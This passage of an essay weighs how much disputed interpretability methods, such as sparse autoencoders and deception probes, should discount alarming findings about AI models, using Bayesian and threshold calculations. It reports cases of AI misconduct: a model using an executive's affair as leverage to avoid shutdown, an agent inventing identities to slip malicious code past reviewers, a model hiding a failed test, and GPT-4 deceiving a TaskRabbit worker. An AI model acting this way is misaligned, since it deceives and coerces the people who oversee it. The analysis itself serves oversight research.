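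It is harder to separate the effects of the incidents from those of the insiders' warnings. Congress had known about the attack for six weeks when Irwin described Congress as quiet, and the mood changed within days of Coxon's announcement, which suggests that Coxon made a difference. But news of a second incident, the takeover of a German website by OpenAI's agents, broke on the same day as Irwin's article, and the Senate returned from recess ten days later. Coxon's warning also probably sounded more credible because agents had just done some of what safety researchers had been predicting.

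Several cases don't fit the pattern:

- **A government test.** The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, got four popular chatbots to produce information useful for planning terrorist attacks. As Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* reports, this led Senator Maggie Hassan to plan hearings. No incident or insider was involved, but Hassan had requested the test herself.
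- **A finding about hidden reasoning.** The Stack reports that Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, publicly cited AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, including its ability to solve much harder problems without showing its reasoning. This is a technical finding about what happens out of sight, though the test as described scored the model's answers and did not read its activations.
- **Unnamed insiders.** In November, Axios reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* quotes quick responses from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Brian Schatz, although the employees were anonymous.
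- **A book.** According to Mowshowitz, Casar had already become worried about human extinction by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, before the attack.

The Astra case is the most informative of these because an official used a subtle result that no incident had made vivid. Narayan had the advantage of a government institute that had run the test and could explain it. American lawmakers more often had to rely on company disclosures, journalists and whoever agreed to testify.

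Legislators seldom saw evidence from inside the models, so none of this shows that they weighed it and found it inadequate. One possible exception is a panel that Sanders held in April 2026, where speakers discussed mechanistic interpretability and the lack of robust tools for detecting misaligned intent, according to a machine-written summary on Citizen Portal. The summary gives more detail about an experiment than about interpretability. In the experiment, a model tried to avoid being shut down by finding evidence of an executive's affair and writing a message to use it as leverage.

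Legislators also had good reason to react more strongly to the attack than to a latent. The attack harmed another company and investigators could document it, while a latent for manipulation can fire in a harmless model. The record therefore can't show whether officials would undervalue an internal finding that was as strong as a behavioural one.

The proposed laws mostly call for tests of what models do. A 2025 Senate bill, whose text appears on Congress.wiki, would create a Department of Energy programme with blind evaluations by third parties and red teams that try to make a model misbehave. In July 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell wanted federal agencies and the National Laboratories to lead the testing of frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Testers under either plan could also use methods that examine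 a model's internals, if they had access to them. Government technical staff would then face the dispute over SAEs when deciding which tools to buy or trust, probably long before a senator had to vote on it.

### Dean Ball's reading

Dean Ball is one of the few people with government experience who have written about the dispute at length. Ball worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025 and helped write the AI Action Plan. In an October 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional on Cammarata's claims, Ball compares neural networks to early steam engines, which people used long before they could explain them with thermodynamics.

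Ball handles the uncertainty well. The essay warns that Cammarata's discovery could be false, or could be true but mean less than Cammarata thinks. Ball recalls doubting in 2024 that networks would ever be perfectly explainable, and quotes the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah's concern that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Ball counters, as Potts did, that researchers have the advantage of complete access to a network's internals.

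Ball's account of what success would bring is more doubtful. In it, developers who had solved interpretability could "simply deactivate or de-emphasize" the parts of a model responsible for cheating and deceiving, and use a near-perfect brain scan to watch for deception while the model was in use. But Cammarata doesn't expect models to have a single part for deception, and the latent for unsafe code in Mythos Preview did not behave like a simple switch when Anthropic steered it. A legislator who took Ball's description literally might ask a company why it had not just turned off its model's capacity to deceive.

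Ball also describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships, insulin and other things that seem unrelated but are all produced in Italy. The example clearly explains Cammarata's idea, and it also illustrates Nanda's objection that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Even an official with no technical training could ask whether the neuron responds to Italian espresso machines but not German ones.

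### How companies and critics answered the warnings

Companies and commentators tried to play down some of the findings, but in the recorded cases they used other arguments. OpenAI responded to the Government Accountability Office's report by saying that the testers had used an older version of ChatGPT. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*, a Turkish news report, describes the reaction to an AISI test in which an Anthropic agent invented online identities to get malicious code past human reviewers. Anthropic replied that AISI had switched off the normal safeguards. AISI had also criticised an OpenAI model, and OpenAI said that the test conditions did not represent everyday use. AISI answered that it routinely tests models without safeguards. The companies' objection is reasonable if the question is how often customers will see such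 behaviour, but weaker if it is what the model will do when the safeguards fail.

Others attacked the people giving the warnings. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued that private auditors such as METR have conflicts of interest, according to Hindustan Times' *Companies need to prove their safety measures work*. Irwin quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya calling the alarm "another Covid hoax".

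None of these replies cited researchers' disagreements about SAEs or interpretability, and no public case is known in which an official, company or lobbyist used those disagreements to dismiss a finding. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, since much lobbying is private. It is also a poor guide to the future, because the findings under attack were based on models' behaviour, so doubts about SAEs would have been irrelevant to them. In the one prominent case where doubts about detection methods did matter, METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, they weakened the case for a reassuring conclusion.

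## How much the dispute should discount one alarming finding

An official can use Bayes' rule to work out how far expert disagreement about the tools justifies dismissing a finding from a model's internals. The probabilities and costs in the example below are all illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real model.

### An alarm from a detector that may not work

Suppose an official sees a 5% chance that a new model has a hidden dangerous trait, such as a tendency to deceive auditors. A detector that reads the model's activations fires 80% of the time if the model has the trait and 10% of the time if it doesn't, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

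$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

where the odds are the chance that the trait is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The alarm changes them to 8 to 19, which is a probability of 8 ÷ 27, or about 30%.

This assumes that the detector works. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model a doubtful instrument as one that is either reliable or "no better than a randomizer", and the same approach suits a disputed detector. Let *q* be the probability that the method is uninformative, and suppose that an uninformative detector fires 30% of the time whether or not the trait is present. Then

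$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{trait}) = 0.8(1-q) + 0.3q$$

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no trait}) = 0.1(1-q) + 0.3q$$

| | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if the trait is present | 80% | 55% | 40% |
| Chance of an alarm if it is absent | 10% | 20% | 26% |
| Likelihood ratio | 8 | 2.75 | 1.54 |
| Probability of the trait after an alarm | 30% | 13% | 7.5% |

With q = 0.5, the result is lower than the midpoint between 5% and 30% (about 17%), because the alarm is also evidence about the detector. Among models like this one, a working detector would fire 13.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1), while an uninformative one would fire 30% of the time. The alarm therefore raises the probability that the detector is uninformative from 50% to about 69%.

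The 13% result also depends on the assumption that an uninformative detector fires 30% of the time. If it fired only 10% of the time, the result would be 19%, and if it fired 60% of the time, the result would be under 10%. Running the same analysis on a randomised network, as in the control tests, is one way to estimate this rate.

### Adding evidence from behaviour

Suppose investigators also find a log in which the model hid a failed test from its user, and such behaviour is five times as likely in a model with the trait as in one without it. If the two findings are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. With q = 0.5, the combined ratio is 2.75 × 5 = 13.75, the odds become 13.75 to 19, and the probability rises to about 42%. The log alone would have given 21%, so the detector's finding doubles the probability even though the detector has a 50% chance of being worthless.

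Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to persuade people to take strong action, however well supported it is. It says internal methods are better used to find inputs on which the model does something bad that people can understand. It also warns against searching too hard for such inputs, because enough searching might make any model look misaligned.

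Multiplying the ratios is wrong if both pieces of evidence could mislead for the same reason. For example, a contrived test might lead a harmless model to play a villain, which could set off the detector and produce the incriminating log.

Repeating a test with the same detector is much less useful than finding a different kind of evidence. If an uninformative detector fires at random each time, a second alarm raises the probability from 13% to about 28%, nearly as much as an alarm from a separate detector would. But a bad latent is more likely to have a consistent fault, such as firing whenever someone questions the model. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticises Bovens and Hartmann's model for treating unreliable sources as random when they may be systematically biased. If an uninformative detector always gives the same result, the second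 alarm raises the probability only from 13% to 14%.

### What silence is worth

The dispute also weakens reassuring results. If the detector certainly works, it raises no alarm for 20% of models with the trait and 90% of models without it. The absence of an alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 0.22 and lowers the probability of the trait from 5% to about 1.2%. With q = 0.5, the chances of no alarm are 45% and 80%, the ratio is 0.56, and the probability falls only to about 2.9%, more than double the figure for a detector that certainly works.

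Lower error rates help surprisingly little. Even if the detector, when it works, never misses the trait and never raises a false alarm, a negative result at q = 0.5 still leaves a probability of about 2.1% that the trait is present, entirely because the method might be uninformative. Lowering that figure further requires better evidence that the method works, or a second method that would not fail for the same reason.

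Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the general point about reports that call a disaster extremely unlikely. If X is the disaster and A is the report's argument being sound, then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is flawed, the true figure is just over one in a million, a thousand times higher. Allowing for a flawed argument can greatly raise a very low estimate of risk but hardly changes a moderate one. A developer who claims near-certainty that a model is safe therefore has far more to prove about its methods than a researcher who says the model needs another look.

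Behavioural tests are also open to doubt. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, notes that people often treat good behaviour in tests as evidence of alignment without examining that inference. The inference is weak if the model recognised that it was being tested.

### When doubt changes the decision

Whether 13% is high enough to act on depends on the costs. Medicine has a simple formula for this, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, explain. Let *B* be the net benefit of acting if the condition is present, and *H* the net harm of acting if it is absent. Acting is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means when the probability *p* is above

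$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + B/H}$$

The formula counts the harm twice if the condition is defined by the harm that acting would prevent. For an AI model, the condition should therefore be a trait such as "deceives auditors" rather than "causes a disaster".

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) uses two probability thresholds to decide whether a doctor should withhold treatment, order more tests or treat at once. An official could similarly do nothing, order more tests or delay a model's release. Suppose that extra tests cost $10 million if the model is harmless and bring a net benefit of $490 million if it is harmful. The tests are worthwhile if the probability that the model is harmful is above 10 ÷ (10 + 490), or 2%. If delaying the release, compared with only running the tests, costs $100 million when the model is harmless and brings a net benefit of $900 million when it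 is harmful, delay is worthwhile above a probability of 100 ÷ (100 + 900), or 10%.

At 5%, before the detector gives a result, the official should order the extra tests. An alarm from a trusted detector (30%) justifies a delay, and so does the same alarm with q = 0.5 (13%). Above a q of about 0.64, the alarm justifies the tests but not the delay, as with q = 0.8 (7.5%). If a trusted detector raises no alarm (1.2%), the official can skip the tests, but a q above about 0.26 makes them worthwhile again. With these costs, it takes much less doubt to reverse the decision to skip the tests than to reverse the decision to delay.

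The answer depends on the threshold for acting. For a drastic step with a threshold of 25%, such as withdrawing a widely used model, a q of just 0.1 would tip the decision against acting on the alarm. In general, the dispute affects the decision only when the threshold lies between the probability with the doubt and the probability without it. Otherwise the official can decide without settling the dispute.

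A very large potential harm lowers the threshold for delay. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a failure could be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. If the harm lowers the threshold below about 1.2%, the official should delay the release even when a trusted detector finds nothing, so an argument about the detector doesn't affect the decision. Price acknowledges the objection that such reasoning could forbid almost anything, and answers that officials have to rely on experts to say which dangers are credible.

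### Doubts about one method and findings from another

No single *q* applies to all interpretability methods. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish methods that break a network into parts and then work out what each part does from methods that start with a concept and look for it in the network. SAEs belong to the first group, and an alarm from an SAE latent can be meaningless because the SAE found the wrong parts or because somebody mislabelled the latent. Linear probes belong to the second group. Researchers choose a probe's concept before training it, so they don't have to guess afterwards what its direction means, and most criticism of SAEs has little bearing on it.

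Google DeepMind's own choices show the difference. Its interpretability team cut back basic research on SAEs, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that the company now uses probes in Gemini to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. When a probe is uncertain, a language model checks the case. In their tests, this combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. Sending uncertain cases for a further check follows the same principle as the official's middle option of ordering more tests.

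An official might start with a q of 0.8 for an untested latent and 0.2 for a probe that has passed tests on new kinds of data. If the detectors otherwise have the error rates assumed above, an alarm from the latent gives 7.5% and one from the probe gives 21%.

Probes also have faults. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, describes a worse failure in a simple game. A model knows a secret, either 0 or 1, and should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe for the true value using only conversations with allies, where the true value and the expected answer always match. On conversations with rivals, its AUROC was 0.006, meaning it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. It had apparently learned to track the expected answer, so a monitor that relied on it would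 have tended to pass lies as honest. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The game is artificial, since the prompt states the secret, but it shows that a detector can do worse than chance.

Even linear probes for deception vary too much to share one *q*. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions used when building a probe, explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Probes matched to a particular type of deception also did better than a single general one.

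### Objections to the calculation

One objection is that outsiders cannot estimate *q*, and specialists struggle with it too. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret service agent who must reassure the President about a security breach. Gemini answered in the style of a novel, describing its own posture and racing pulse. This suggests that it took the prompt as fiction, so a detector that flags this answer may be detecting role-play rather than strategic deception.

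Labels are clearer when researchers plant the behaviour themselves. *AuditBench* (2026) gives an AI investigator various tools and measures how often it identifies a hidden behaviour. In one group of models, tools that read internals raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. In another, they made almost no difference, and the best tools that worked only by prompting did better. According to *Pando* (2026), an internal tool can seem to help only because the investigator also questioned the model more effectively, so a fair comparison needs a prompting method with the same budget. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

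Published error rates can mislead even when they are accurate. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe for false claims by AI agents, which used an open model's activations as it read transcripts of the agents' work. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. At a setting that raised false alarms on 2% of harmless turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts. Dividing 56.8% by 2% gives 28, but this is not a valid likelihood ratio, because the first rate is per transcript and the second is per turn. The agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, about 28% of honest runs of that length would have at least one, and the likelihood ratio for a transcript would be about 2. The high AUROC suggests that the true ratio is well above 2, but it can't be calculated from the published rates.

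So an official can't calculate *q* to two decimal places, but in the example they only need to judge whether it is above or below 0.64. The type of method, its record on new data and its control tests may be enough for that. If they aren't, the official can check whether the decision changes between the lowest and highest plausible values of *q*. An official who refuses to estimate *q* still in effect assumes a value, either 0 by ignoring the dispute or 1 by ignoring the finding.

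Critics and defenders also have interests. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that researchers worried about AI may read too much into alarming behaviour. It compares this with the 1970s, when researchers believed that apes were learning sign language until Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs. Developers have an incentive to play down an alarming finding when it threatens a release. Price treats the urge to discredit an unwelcome messenger as a danger sign, but accepts that motives matter when they bear on the credibility of the advice. Terrace had hoped to prove that the chimpanzee could use language, but the outcome changed because there was a complete record in which the signs could be counted.

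The hardest objection to answer is that the public sees only selected findings. Suppose a team tries 20 detectors, all of which work as described and make errors independently, and announces only that one fired. Even if the model is harmless, there is an 88% chance that at least one fires (1 − 0.9²⁰). The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 8 to about 1.1, and the announcement raises a 5% prior to less than 6%, even with q = 0. Selective retelling can also make a result more alarming. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which became famous for trying to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) and pretending to be blind to persuade the worker. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

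Selection can distort reassuring findings in the same way, if a developer runs several detectors and publishes results only from the ones that detected nothing. The remedy is to find out how many detectors the team tried, or to repeat the test with a detector and threshold fixed in advance.

### Questions to ask about a finding

An official who has an hour with the researchers, and no time to learn the field, could ask:

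1. Which method produced this finding, and do the published criticisms apply to that method or to a different one?
2. How often does the detector fire when a model is honestly discussing the same subject, and did you measure hits and false alarms over the same unit, such as a whole conversation?
3. How many detectors, prompts and models did you try, and what did the others show?
4. What did the model actually do, and would that worry you if the detector turned out to be worthless?
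5. Would you have accepted silence from this detector as evidence that the model was safe?

The official should also judge, without the researchers' help, how much harm each possible response would do if the finding were wrong, and how much harm waiting would do if it were right.
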